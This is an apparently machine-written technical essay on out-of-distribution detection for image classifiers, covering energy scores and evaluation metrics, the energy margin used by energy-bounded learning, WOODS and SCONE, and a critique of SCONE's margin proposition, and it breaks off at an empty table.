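# The margin between an out-of-distribution boundary and the training data: effects on detection and on generalisation

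## Shifted inputs, unfamiliar inputs and the energy score

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a deployed machine-learning model differs from its training data. It matters most for classifiers, models that assign each input to one class on a fixed list. An ordinary classifier cannot reject an input, so it assigns even a picture of something outside its list to one of its classes, often with high confidence. Engineers therefore add a detector, a rule that marks each input IN (accept and classify) or OUT (reject).

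A detector draws a boundary around familiar inputs, and its designer has to decide how wide a margin to leave between that boundary and the training data. The margin affects detection, but it can also affect how well the classifier handles familiar objects under new conditions. Researchers have mostly studied this second problem separately, as out-of-distribution generalisation.

### Sun, snow and a deer

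Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise cars, trucks and bicycles, using street photographs taken in sunny weather. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar driving example to separate the kinds of input that such a system will receive on the road.

A new photograph of a car in sunshine is in-distribution (ID) data because it comes from the same distribution as the labelled training set. The system should accept it and answer "car". A photograph of a car in snow is covariate-shifted data (in statistics, a covariate is an input variable). The pixels look different but the right answer is still "car", so the system should accept it too. A photograph of a deer on the road is a semantic outlier. The deer belongs to none of the three classes, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong, and the detector should mark the photograph OUT.

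The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers both the snowy car and the deer. In many papers, "OOD accuracy" refers to inputs like the car and "OOD detection" to inputs like the deer, sometimes in the same table. "Shifted accuracy" is a less ambiguous name for accuracy on the snowy cars.

Recent surveys, such as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), define the two shifts using P(X), the distribution of inputs, and P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given an input. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Under semantic shift, P(Y|X) changes because new classes appear. The second definition fits the deer a little awkwardly, since the training data define no label probabilities for deer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) says that covariate shifts preserve the label,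 while semantic shifts bring in unseen classes for which "the model has no hope of reaching a correct label".

Tamang and colleagues want one model to handle both detection and generalisation, and they define its objective as the sum of two risks, one on covariate-shifted inputs and one on semantically shifted inputs. By contrast, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) treats detection and generalisation as different problems that need very different approaches. Li and colleagues urge developers to choose deliberately between the two, and would rather have a model cope with noisy images or scans from another hospital than only flag them.

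Some researchers disagree that the snowy car belongs inside the boundary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts corrupted and restyled versions of known classes among the inputs that a detector should catch. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, defend this practice for medicine. They used photographs of skin lesions, some with ink marks or colour charts that were absent from the classifier's training data. The marks left the diagnosis unchanged but lowered the classifier's accuracy substantially. They argue that a covariate shift can hide or distort the evidence needed for a decision, in which case a correct answer is luck. They place such shifts on a continuum from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible.

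That seems right. The case for leaving room around the training data depends on a snowy photograph still showing a recognisable car. If the snow has buried the car, it is better to reject the photograph.

### Logits, softmax and energy

For each input x, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers f₁(x), …, f_K(x), called logits. The class with the largest logit is the answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

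p(class k) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

An early and still popular detector rejects an input when its largest softmax probability is low. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to use the denominator instead. Leaving out a temperature parameter that detectors can simply set to one, the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

A confident set of logits for car, truck and bicycle might be (6, 1, 0). The exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. The natural logarithm of that sum is 6.01, so the energy is −6.01. For a flat set, (−2, −2, −2), each exponential is 0.135, the sum is 0.406 and the energy is +0.90. Two more flat sets show how the energy can differ when the softmax probabilities are the same.

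| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0) | 0.99 | −6.01 |
| (−2, −2, −2) | 0.33 | +0.90 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| (6, 6, 6) | 0.33 | −7.10 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it lowers the energy by that constant. Liu and colleagues give an example from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes, received almost the same top softmax probability (1.0 and 0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

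Liu and colleagues attribute the low energy of familiar inputs to the standard training loss, which pushes up the logit of the correct class on every training example. Energy falls as the largest logit rises. This is only a tendency, because the loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit for an input would change its energy but not the loss, so the loss does not fix the absolute level of the energy.

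An energy detector labels an input OUT if its energy E(x) is above a threshold t, and IN otherwise. With t = 0, the logits (6, 1, 0) are labelled IN and (−2, −2, −2) OUT. The logits (0, 0, 0) are also labelled IN, even though they favour no class. With three equal logits, the energy is positive only when each logit is below −1.10, which is minus the logarithm of three. The house number, with an energy of −7.11, would easily be labelled IN. Zero is therefore a poor threshold for an ordinary classifier, and developers choose one after training by looking at the energies of ID data. Zero becomes a meaningful boundary when the training itself pushes energies to one side of it or the other, as in WOODS (2022) and SCONE (2023), the method of Bai and colleagues.

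### Measuring success

Suppose the company tests its system on 35 photographs, with these invented energies:

| Photographs | Energies |
|---|---|
| 20 vehicles in sun | 18 between −12 and −7, then −4 and −2 |
| 10 vehicles in snow | −9, −8, −7.5, −6.5, −6, −5.5, −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 |
| 5 deer | −5, −3, −1, 0, 1 |

ID accuracy is the share of sunny photographs that the classifier labels correctly. If it gets 19 of the 20 right, ID accuracy is 95%. Shifted accuracy is the share of snowy photographs that it labels correctly, so 7 right out of 10 gives 70%.

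FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID data, so lower is better. By convention, ID data is the positive class, which makes an accepted deer a false positive. Accepting 19 of the 20 sunny photographs puts the threshold at −4. At that threshold the detector also accepts one of the five deer, the one at −5, so FPR95 is 20%.

AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that the score ranks a random ID input as more familiar than a random outlier. Twenty sunny photographs and five deer make 100 pairs. Eighteen of the sunny photographs have lower energy than all five deer, which gives 90 correctly ranked pairs. The sunny photograph at −4 has lower energy than four deer and the one at −2 has lower energy than three, which brings the total to 97 and the AUROC to 0.97. A score that carried no information would get about 0.5.

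Measured FPR95 varies a great deal with the data. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Liu and colleagues found that energy had an average FPR95 of 33% over six collections of outliers, compared with 51% for the largest softmax probability. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs. Scores computed from logits, including energy, had an average FPR95 above 60%.

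None of these four measurements shows how many shifted inputs the detector rejects. At the threshold of −4, it rejects four of the ten snowy photographs. Shifted accuracy, as Bai and colleagues define it, scores the classifier's label on every shifted input, whether or not the detector rejects that input. FPR95 and AUROC are calculated from the deer and the sunny photographs alone. A system could therefore have excellent figures on all four measurements and still reject every vehicle in snow.

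*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, already addresses this problem with a "full-spectrum" test that counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID. In the example, this adds 50 pairs from the snowy photographs, of which the score ranks 39 correctly, and the AUROC drops from 0.97 to 0.91. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still reports results on the test and describes the shifted inputs as an added difficulty that confounds the model.

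### What "margin" can mean

Writers on this subject use the word "margin", or the idea behind it, for quantities of quite different kinds.

One relevant distance is between sets of data, such as how far the snowy photographs lie from the sunny ones, and how far the deer lie from both. Researchers usually measure it between features, the internal numbers from which a network's last layer computes the logits. The theory of Bai and colleagues assumes that every shifted input has an ID input of the same class within a distance δ (delta) of it in feature space. This distance depends on the data and the feature map, so moving a threshold doesn't change it.

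A margin can also be a gap in a score. Liu and colleagues fine-tune a classifier with a penalty on ID inputs whose energy is above one limit and on outliers whose energy is below a second, higher limit, which opens a gap between the two groups. SCONE constrains the ID side by forcing the energy of nearly all ID data below a negative number η (eta), the energy margin, while the boundary in training stays at zero. With η = −10, all but a small permitted fraction of the sunny cars have energy at least ten units below the boundary.

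"Margin" can also refer to the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the other logits. For a car with logits (6, 1, 0), this margin is 5. It indicates how much disturbance the answer "car" can withstand before another class has a higher logit.

An input can have a large margin in one of these senses and a small margin in another. The logits (6, 6, 6) have an energy of −7.10, well inside a boundary at zero, but no gap between classes. The logits (−1, −9, −9) have a gap of 8 but an energy of +1.00, so a detector with its threshold at zero rejects the input even though the classifier gives one class almost all the probability. Turning an energy margin into a guarantee about labels requires a further assumption that relates the logits to one another.

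An outlier's distance from the training data also does not reliably predict its score. On the skin-lesion classifier that Anthony and colleagues studied, one widely used detector had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions in colour, than for black ink, which does not. This is the reverse of the common view, which Valdenegro-Toro also teaches, that "near" outliers are hard to detect and "far" ones are easy. The detector scores distances between features and does not use energy, so the result is only weak evidence about energy scores, but it does show that an outlier a person would judge close to the training data need not be close by the detector's measure. How much a score can change over a given distance depends on how steeply the network's output changes with its input, so any argument from δ to η has to include that steepness.

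### Where the boundary should lie

With the classifier fixed, the choice of threshold is a plain trade. In the invented test it looks like this:

| Threshold | Sunny accepted | Snowy accepted | Deer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| −4 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| 0 | 20 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 5 |

The strict threshold rejects every deer but also most of the snowy vehicles, and it barely changes the results on the sunny photographs. A company that checked only ID data would therefore see little reason not to use it. Whether it is the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For a car at speed, failing to flag a deer may well do more harm than rejecting a vehicle needlessly.

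Training complicates this trade-off because it changes the energies, which are computed from the same logits the classifier uses. If training places the boundary close to the sunny photographs, the snowy ones fall outside it, and raising their energy lowers their logits. Bai and colleagues argue that this also makes the predicted probabilities more even across the classes. The system then rejects the snowy car and also misclassifies it, so with a more lenient threshold after training, the system would accept the car but still mislabel it.

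Their remedy is to keep the training data well inside the boundary, expecting the snowy cars to fall inside too because they are close to the sunny ones. The margin needed depends on δ and on the steepness of the network. The outliers, here the deer, limit how wide the margin can be. If some deer lie as close to the sunny cars as the snowy cars do, a margin wide enough to include the snowy cars may also include those deer.

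## How a margin is written into training

Moving the threshold of a trained classifier does not change its energies. To change them, engineers add terms to the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. Energy-bounded learning (2020), WOODS (2022) and SCONE (2023) all do this. They differ in what data they need and in whether the margin is a penalty weighed against other terms or a limit that training must meet.

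### Two limits on the energy

Liu and colleagues take a classifier that has already learned its classes and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training for a short time, in their case ten passes through the data. Besides the labelled ID data they use an auxiliary collection of outliers. Theirs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large set of small pictures from the web, after they had removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR-10 or in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The objective is

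cross-entropy on ID data + 0.1 × L_energy

Cross-entropy is the standard classification loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The other part is

L_energy = average over ID data of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

Both terms are squared hinges. A squared hinge is zero on one side of a limit, and on the other side it grows with the square of the distance from the limit. An ID input adds to the penalty when its energy is above m_in, and an outlier adds to it when its energy is below m_out. The best values were m_in = −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out = −5 for both. (The paper's description of the search prints the two lists of candidate values the wrong way round.)

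Before fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 photograph from the earlier example had an energy of −11.19. That is 11.81 above its limit, so it would add 139 to the sum over ID data. The house number, at −7.11, is 2.11 below its limit and would add 4.5 to the sum over outliers. An ID photograph at −25 or an outlier at −3 would add nothing. The penalty also applies outside the range between m_in and m_out, although Liu and colleagues summarise it as falling within that range. For example, an ID photograph at −3 would be penalised more heavily than one at −11.

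They also tried a single hinge on the difference between an ID energy and an outlier energy. The difference stayed stable but the energies did not settle, probably because this objective, like cross-entropy alone, does not constrain their overall level. Two separate limits do constrain it. WOODS and SCONE also need a fixed level, because they put the boundary at zero.

Fine-tuning cut the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 33% to 3.3%, and the error on ID data fell slightly, from 5.2% to 4.9%. However, Liu and colleagues warn that setting m_in too low can make training difficult and detection worse.

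Neither hinge term includes covariate-shifted data, so the energy of a snowy car after fine-tuning depends on whether the network processes it more like a sunny car or more like an outlier. If photographs of snowy cars were included in the auxiliary collection by mistake, the outlier term would push their energies above −5. The method therefore depends on a collection without such images, which takes work to assemble. Even then, the collection may not resemble the outliers the system encounters later.

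### Learning from unlabelled mixtures

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, raise both of these objections and propose to use wild data instead. A deployed classifier receives such data anyway, and nobody has to label it. In their method, WOODS, the wild data are a mixture in which a share π are outliers and the rest are ID data. Covariate-shifted data do not appear in the model. Training should

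minimise the share of wild data with E(x) ≤ 0

subject to two limits: at most a share α of the labelled ID data may have energy above zero, and the classification loss on ID data may be at most τ. In the experiments α was 5% and τ was twice the loss of the classifier before fine-tuning.

It may seem odd to train a detector to reject a pile of inputs that are mostly familiar. The reason it works is visible when the accepted share of wild data is written as a weighted sum. Let a_in be the share of ID data that the detector accepts and a_out the share of outliers that it accepts. Then

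accepted share of wild data = (1 − π) · a_in + π · a_out

Suppose that π is 10%. The detector can lower the total by rejecting ID data, but only up to a limit of 5%, which it reaches at the optimum. The total is then 0.855 + 0.1 · a_out, and the detector can lower it further only by rejecting outliers, so training doesn't need labels that identify the outliers among the wild inputs.

The argument is older than WOODS. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2009), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection*, state it with probability densities. Write h_in, h_out and h_wild for the densities of ID data, outliers and wild data at an input x. Dividing the mixture by h_in gives

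h_wild(x) / h_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · h_out(x) / h_in(x)

The left ratio rises exactly when the right one does, so the two rank all inputs in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test that rejects a given share of ID data rejects the inputs with the highest ratio. The best test for telling ID data from wild data is therefore also the best for telling ID data from outliers. This holds for any π above zero, even if its value is unknown.

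In practice, training finds only an approximate solution, and this is where π matters. Suppose that a detector accepts a share of wild data that is larger by L than the best detector allowed by the limit, and that it exceeds the limit α by at most ε. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the share of outliers it accepts is then above the best possible by at most

(L + (1 − π) · ε) / π

To see why π is in the denominator, suppose 100 of 1,000 wild inputs are outliers and a detector accepts ten more inputs than it should. The error on the wild data is one percentage point. If all ten extra inputs are outliers, the error on the outliers is ten points. If only ten of the 1,000 inputs were outliers, the same ten mistakes could make that error 100 points.

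Katz-Samuels and colleagues extend the result to a smooth loss that a network can be trained on, for the case of two classes. With n labelled inputs and m wild ones, and with high probability,

outlier loss ≤ best possible + c · (ε_n + ε_m) / π

where c is a constant. The losses on ID data exceed their own limits by at most a constant times ε_n, without the factor 1/π. Each ε is the sum of a term that shrinks with the square root of the sample size and a measure of how well the network could fit random labels. If both parts shrink at that rate, a mixture with a tenth as many outliers needs about a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee.

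For large networks, the bound is a guide but does not give a usable number. These networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so the second part of ε need not shrink at all. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that other features of their training limit what the network can fit. These include a penalty on large weights, a low learning rate and starting from an already trained classifier.

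Their experiments agree with the direction of the bound, but the effect is much smaller than in the worst case. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and random web images as outliers, FPR95 rose from 10% when the wild data consisted entirely of outliers to 24% when only 5% of them were, so a twentyfold drop in the share of outliers raised the error about two and a half times.

WOODS also performed better than a fixed penalty on mixed data. When outliers made up 10% of the wild data, its FPR95 averaged 3.8% over five datasets. Energy-bounded learning, which treated all the wild data as outliers, including the ID photographs, had an FPR95 of 8.5% on the same mixture.

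### Adding covariate-shifted data to the mixture

On a real road, the wild data would also include vehicles in snow. Bai and colleagues therefore model wild data as a mixture of three parts. In their main experiments 50% of it is covariate-shifted data, 10% is outliers and the remaining 40% is ID data. (The caption to their main results gives the first two figures the other way round.) The quantity that WOODS minimises is now

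accepted share of wild data = 0.4 · a_in + 0.5 · a_shifted + 0.1 · a_out

Rejecting one more percentage point of the shifted data lowers the total by half a point, compared with a tenth of a point for the outliers. Neither limit restricts how much shifted data is rejected, because both are calculated on ID data alone.

Consider 1,000 wild photographs, of which 400 show vehicles in sun, 500 show vehicles in snow and 100 show deer. All three detectors below use their full allowance of 5% on the sunny vehicles:

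| Detector | Sunny accepted | Snowy accepted | Deer accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the deer only | 380 | 500 | 0 | 880 |
| Rejects the snowy vehicles only | 380 | 0 | 100 | 480 |
| Rejects both | 380 | 0 | 0 | 380 |

The company wants the detector in the top row, but WOODS gives that detector the worst total of the three. Even a detector that accepts every deer gets a much lower total, as long as it rejects the snow. The smallest region that still contains 95% of the sunny vehicles gets the lowest total, so training moves the boundary up against the ID data.

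The five-to-one weighting makes the problem worse but does not cause it. If a network can separate both the shifted data and the outliers from the ID data, rejecting both gives the lowest total, whatever their relative shares. Bai and colleagues saw this effect in a small test where outliers outnumbered the shifted data. The ID data were handwritten digits, and the wild data contained 30% corrupted digits and 40% pictures of clothing. WOODS detected the clothing almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0.2%, but its accuracy was 97.9% on clean digits and only 88.1% on corrupted ones. The relative weights matter most when the network cannot reject all the unfamiliar data and some errors are unavoidable.

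This is consistent with the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues, in which everything in the wild data that is not ID data counts as novel. In the road example, that is 60% of the photographs, and five-sixths of those show ordinary vehicles. The factor 1/π is therefore smaller than it would be if only the deer counted as novel. WOODS becomes very good at the wrong task, separating sunny vehicles from everything else.

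Rejecting a snowy car also pushes down its logit for "car", since an energy above zero is possible only if every logit is negative.

### SCONE moves the limit on ID data

SCONE keeps the objective of WOODS and changes one of its limits. Training should

minimise the share of wild data with E(x) ≤ 0

subject to the limits that at most a share α of the ID data has E(x) ≥ η, and that the classification error on ID data is at most τ. With η = 0 there is no margin and the method is WOODS.

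The objective still falls whenever a snowy car's energy rises above zero, since nothing in training marks snowy cars as familiar. The limit protects them indirectly, because a network whose output changes gradually cannot easily give a sunny car an energy below η and a similar snowy car an energy above zero. Bai and colleagues expect the limit to outweigh the objective because training has to satisfy the limit but only has to lower the objective as far as possible. But a limit on ID data alone cannot rule out a network whose output changes steeply enough to satisfy the limit and still reject snowy cars.

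Energy-bounded learning also leaves an energy gap, from −23 to −5 on CIFAR-10, and in that sense m_in is the forerunner of η. The gap has a different effect than in SCONE because the data on its far side are clean outliers. In energy-bounded learning, a single ID photograph far above m_in can dominate the sum of squares, while SCONE counts it as one of the exceptions α permits, however high its energy.

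### From counts to a trainable loss

A network learns by gradients, that is, by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the objective. Counting how many inputs lie above a limit is useless for this purpose, since a tiny change usually leaves the count the same. WOODS and SCONE replace each count with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In SCONE the two shares become

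wild term = average over wild data of 1 / (1 + exp(w · E(x)))

ID term = average over ID data of 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (E(x) − η)))

The number w sets how steep the S is, and the network learns it along with its weights. The formulas in the WOODS paper use the opposite sign for w, which is equivalent if w is negative there. The classification limit uses cross-entropy instead of a count of errors.

The argument about mixtures still holds with the sigmoid because its values at z and −z always add up to one, just as the accepted and rejected shares do. The wild loss of WOODS therefore still splits into an ID part and an outlier part. Katz-Samuels and colleagues use this symmetry in their proof.

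The smooth limit is not quite the same as the original one, however. With w = 1 and η = −10, an ID input adds the following amounts to the average:

| Energy | Hard count | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0 | 0.007 |
| −12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −8 | 1 | 0.88 |

The smooth limit can be stricter than η suggests, because if all ID data had the same energy, that energy would have to be about −12.9 to bring the average down to 5%. It can also be looser, because each input at or above η counts as at least a half in the average, so up to 10% of the ID data could lie there with the average still at 5%. A larger w brings the two versions closer together.

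Software can also differ from the paper. *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.scone*, from the open-source detector library pytorch-ood, puts η in the wild term and keeps the limit on ID data at zero. Adding the same constant to all the logits can in principle convert one arrangement into the other, because it doesn't change the cross-entropy. But the values of η do not carry over directly. The library's default is +1, whereas every margin Bai and colleagues tested was negative, so developers should check the sign before copying a value from the paper.

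### Meeting the limits during training

Both methods use the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns a problem with limits into a series of problems without them. For each limit, let u be the amount by which the network exceeds it, for example the ID term minus α. Two further numbers control the pressure to bring u down: a multiplier λ and a penalty weight β. The training loss is the wild term plus, for each of the two limits,

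λu + (β/2)u² if βu + λ ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2β) otherwise

The second case does not depend on u, so a limit that the network meets comfortably exerts no pressure at all. Training then proceeds in this order:

1. Start from a classifier that has already learned the ID classes.
2. Draw 128 labelled ID inputs and 128 wild inputs, calculate the loss on them, and adjust the network's weights and w by one gradient step. Repeat this until the end of the epoch, a fixed number of such steps.
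3. Calculate both limits on the whole labelled training set. Raise λ for a limit that the network exceeds, in proportion to u, and lower it for a limit with room to spare.
4. If the network still exceeds a limit by more than a set tolerance, multiply that limit's β by a fixed factor (1.1 or 1.5 in the WOODS experiments).
5. Begin the next epoch with the new λ and β.

Suppose the ID term is 0.15 and α is 0.05, so u is 0.10, and suppose λ starts at 0 and β at 1. The pressure on the ID term, λ + βu, is then 0.10. At the end of the epoch, λ rises to 0.10 if its learning rate is one, and β rises to 1.5. If u is still 0.10, the pressure is now 0.25. It keeps growing as long as the ID term exceeds α.

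The advantage over energy-bounded learning, which fixes the weight at 0.1, is that the engineer can set a requirement, such as 5% of ID data, and have the weight adjusted during training to meet it. Meeting it is not guaranteed, because the method's standard theory covers convex problems, which neural network training is not, and because small random batches give only approximate estimates of the limits. Katz-Samuels and colleagues checked their own training and found that the network met the ID limit to within a tolerance of 0.05. Since the limit α was also 0.05, the ID term could be as high as 0.10.

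### Choosing η without labels

The engineer must choose η, because the objective does not determine it. Liu and colleagues chose their two limits by measuring FPR95 on a validation set, a method that requires known outliers. Bai and colleagues assume that the engineer has only another batch of wild data, with the three kinds of input still mixed together. They train a network for each of eight values of η, from 0 to −50, and record the share of this batch that each detector marks OUT.

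On Bai and colleagues' mixture, a detector that rejects all shifted data, all outliers and 5% of the ID data would mark 62% of the batch OUT, while one that rejects the outliers and 5% of everything else would mark 14.5%. The measured share fell only from 58% to 56% as η went from 0 to −2. At −10 it was 17%, and beyond that it hardly changed. They take the drop, here at η = −10, as the sign that the detector has stopped rejecting the shifted data. Accuracy on the shifted data, which they could check because they had built the mixture, jumped at the same value.

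Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe a rule for wild validation data that uses the same share in the opposite way. Among detectors that accept 95% of ID data, they choose the one that accepts the least wild data. This is sound when everything in the mixture other than the ID data is an outlier. For the figures above, the rule would give η = 0, which marks the largest share OUT and leaves the snowy cars outside the boundary.

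Bai and colleagues describe their rule as a heuristic, and their mixture suits it. A 38-point fall in the share marked OUT has to come mainly from the shifted data, because outliers make up only 10% of the batch. If each group made up 10%, an eight-point fall could mean that the detector had begun to accept either snowy cars or deer. The eight candidate values also leave a gap at the critical point, between −2 and −10, so a narrower margin might have been enough.

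## What a margin guarantees for shifted inputs

Bai and colleagues give a heuristic for choosing η and also prove Proposition 3.1, from which an engineer could in principle calculate a sufficient margin. The proposition links η to the distance between shifted and ID data through the Lipschitz constant L, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If L is 4 and two inputs are 0.5 apart, their outputs differ by at most 2.

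The proposition is true only for a simplified classifier. Half of its conclusion holds trivially for that classifier, and the other half does not extend to ordinary classifiers.

### Proposition 3.1

Bai and colleagues make these assumptions:

- There are two classes, here cars and trucks, and training does not change the features.
- Every shifted input has an ID input of the same class less than δ away in feature space.
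- The classifier learns one function g, the logit for "car" minus the logit for "truck". It then sets the two logits to g/2 and −g/2, so a positive g means "car" and a negative g means "truck".
- The function g is L-Lipschitz, which means that |g(x) − g(x′)| is at most L times the distance between the features of x and x′.
- Both allowances in the SCONE objective are zero (α = τ = 0), so every ID input has energy below η and the right label.

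Under these assumptions, if

η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

then the classifier labels every shifted input correctly and the detector accepts it. The proof follows a snowy car x_c and a sunny car x that lies within δ of it.

1. The energy of any input is E = −log(exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2)).
2. The larger exponential is exp(|g|/2), so the sum is at most twice that, and −E ≤ |g|/2 + log 2.
3. The sunny car has E(x) < η, so |g(x)| > −2η − 2 log 2. Its label is correct, so g(x) is positive and g(x) > −2η − 2 log 2.
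4. Between the two cars g changes by at most Lδ, so g(x_c) > −2η − 2 log 2 − Lδ.
5. The condition on η makes the right-hand side positive. The snowy car therefore gets the label "car". For trucks the same argument works with the signs reversed.
6. The sum in line 1 is at least exp(|g|/2), so E(x_c) ≤ −|g(x_c)|/2 < η + log 2 + Lδ/2 < 0, and the detector accepts the snowy car.

Lines 2 and 6 use the standard inequality that the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of n numbers lies between the largest number and that number plus log n. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) gives this inequality in general form.

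If L = 4, δ = 0.5 and η = −2, the condition holds because η is below −0.69 − 1 = −1.69. Every sunny car then has g above 4 − 1.39 = 2.61. Every snowy car has g above 2.61 − 2 = 0.61 and an energy below −0.31.

The last energy bound in the published proof is η + log 2, which omits the term Lδ/2 that appears in line 6. In the example, a snowy car's energy can exceed this published bound, which is −1.31. A sunny car with g = 3.97 has an energy just below −2, as the limit requires, but a snowy car 0.4975 away can have g = 1.98, which gives an energy of −1.12. The proposition still holds, because its condition on η is equivalent to requiring that the corrected bound, η + log 2 + Lδ/2, be negative.

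Except for results credited to named papers, the claims from here to the comparison with older work are derived from these definitions and are not published findings.

### A detector that never says OUT

For "analytical convenience", Bai and colleagues set the two logits to g/2 and −g/2, where g is the difference between them. This doesn't affect classification, which depends only on g, but it does affect detection. The sum exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2) is smallest when g = 0, where it equals 2. The energy therefore never exceeds −log 2, or about −0.69, and a detector with its boundary at zero accepts every possible input, including both the snowy car and the deer. The acceptance half of the proposition is true but trivial, because it holds for any input.

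The training objective also has no effect in this setting. SCONE minimises the share of wild data with energy at or below zero, and here that share is 100% for every network. The proposition therefore cannot show that the margin keeps the energy of snowy cars at or below zero when the objective works to raise it, as it usually does.

A lower threshold would make the detector work again, but the energy would carry no information beyond the softmax probabilities, because with tied logits both the energy and the largest probability depend only on |g|. The detector would reject an input when the classifier gave car and truck similar probabilities, and it would accept a deer that looked much more like one than the other.

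### Low energy without a class margin

Suppose instead that the two logits can vary independently, as they do in an ordinary classifier. A sunny car with logits 10 for "car" and 9.9 for "truck" is classified correctly and has an energy of about −10.6, so it meets a limit of η = −10. Line 3 of the proof would imply that its logits differ by more than 18.6, but they differ by only 0.1. If snow lowered the "car" logit by 0.06 and raised the "truck" logit by 0.06, the car would be classified as a truck.

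Low energy gives a weaker guarantee for free logits. By the inequality above, if an input's energy is below η, its largest logit is above |η| − log K, where K is the number of classes. With η = −10 and ten classes, the largest logit is above about 7.7, but a second logit can be almost as large.

In practice, SCONE's limit on cross-entropy makes such narrow gaps rare. The car with logits 10 and 9.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.64. If the average over ID data were at most 0.02, no more than about 3% of that data could have a cross-entropy that high. But WOODS has the same limit, so this protection does not come from η.

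The margin may still help classification indirectly. The smooth loss that SCONE trains on pushes a wild input's logits down most strongly near the boundary, and more weakly as the input's energy falls. With the steepness w set to 1, the slope of the loss is 0.20 at an energy of −1 and 0.00005 at −10. If a snowy car's energy falls to −10 along with that of similar sunny cars, training almost stops pushing its logits down, and the classifier keeps whatever ability it had to recognise the car. This would fit the sudden change that Bai and colleagues saw between η = −2 and η = −10. The effect isn't guaranteed, and it would apply equally to a deer whose energy fell that low.

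### The same η at a different scale

Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies L by ten without changing any label. In the worked example, L rises from 4 to 40, and the proposition then requires η below −10.69 instead of −1.69. A margin of −10 is therefore more than enough for the original network but insufficient for the scaled one, although both classify every input identically.

A value of η is therefore hard to interpret without L. The ratio |η|/L is more useful because it is a distance in feature space. Training can satisfy a more negative η by enlarging the weights of the last layer, and if that is all it does, the larger margin does not help with the snowy cars. Cross-entropy also favours larger logits, because they lower the loss on inputs that the classifier already gets right. Penalties on large weights restrain this growth, but the SCONE objective does not bound L.

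In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant L, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make the same point about gaps between logits. An ordinary network may have a larger gap at an input than a controlled network has, but a much smaller change to the input can close it. They write that without a known and small L, "a large margin says nothing about robustness".

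### A condition with two distances

A version of the result for ordinary classifiers has to leave the logits free and treat acceptance separately from classification. Let there be K classes, and let each logit be L-Lipschitz in the features. (L now bounds each logit, whereas in the proposition it bounded the difference between two.)

If each logit is L-Lipschitz, the energy is too. Over a distance d, no logit can fall by more than Ld, so each exponential in the energy keeps at least a fraction exp(−Ld) of its size, and so does their sum. The energy therefore rises by at most Ld, and by the same reasoning it falls by at most Ld. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) derives a closely related bound from the gradient of the energy with respect to the logits, which is minus the softmax probabilities, a vector of length at most one.

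Now suppose that every ID input has energy below η. A snowy car within δ of a sunny one has energy below η + Lδ. The detector is certain to accept it if that bound is no higher than zero, that is, if

|η| ≥ Lδ

A deer whose nearest ID input is at distance r has energy below η + Lr. The detector can reject the deer only if its energy is able to rise above zero, which requires

|η| < Lr

Together the two conditions confine the margin to the range

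Lδ ≤ |η| < Lr

A margin that meets the lower limit guarantees that the network accepts the snowy car. One that meets the upper limit only makes it possible for the network to reject the deer, and whether it does depends on training. When the margin meets both limits, the objective and the limit on ID data work together as Bai and colleagues intended, because the objective can raise the deer's energy above zero but not the snowy car's.

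With L = 2 and δ = 1.5, the lower limit is 3. If the nearest deer is at r = 4, the upper limit is 8, and any η from −3 down to, but not including, −8 works. If the nearest deer is at r = 1, the upper limit is 2, so no margin meets both aims. The table gives the bound η + Ld, which the energy of each input must stay below.

| η | Snowy car, δ = 1.5 | Deer, r = 4 | Deer, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
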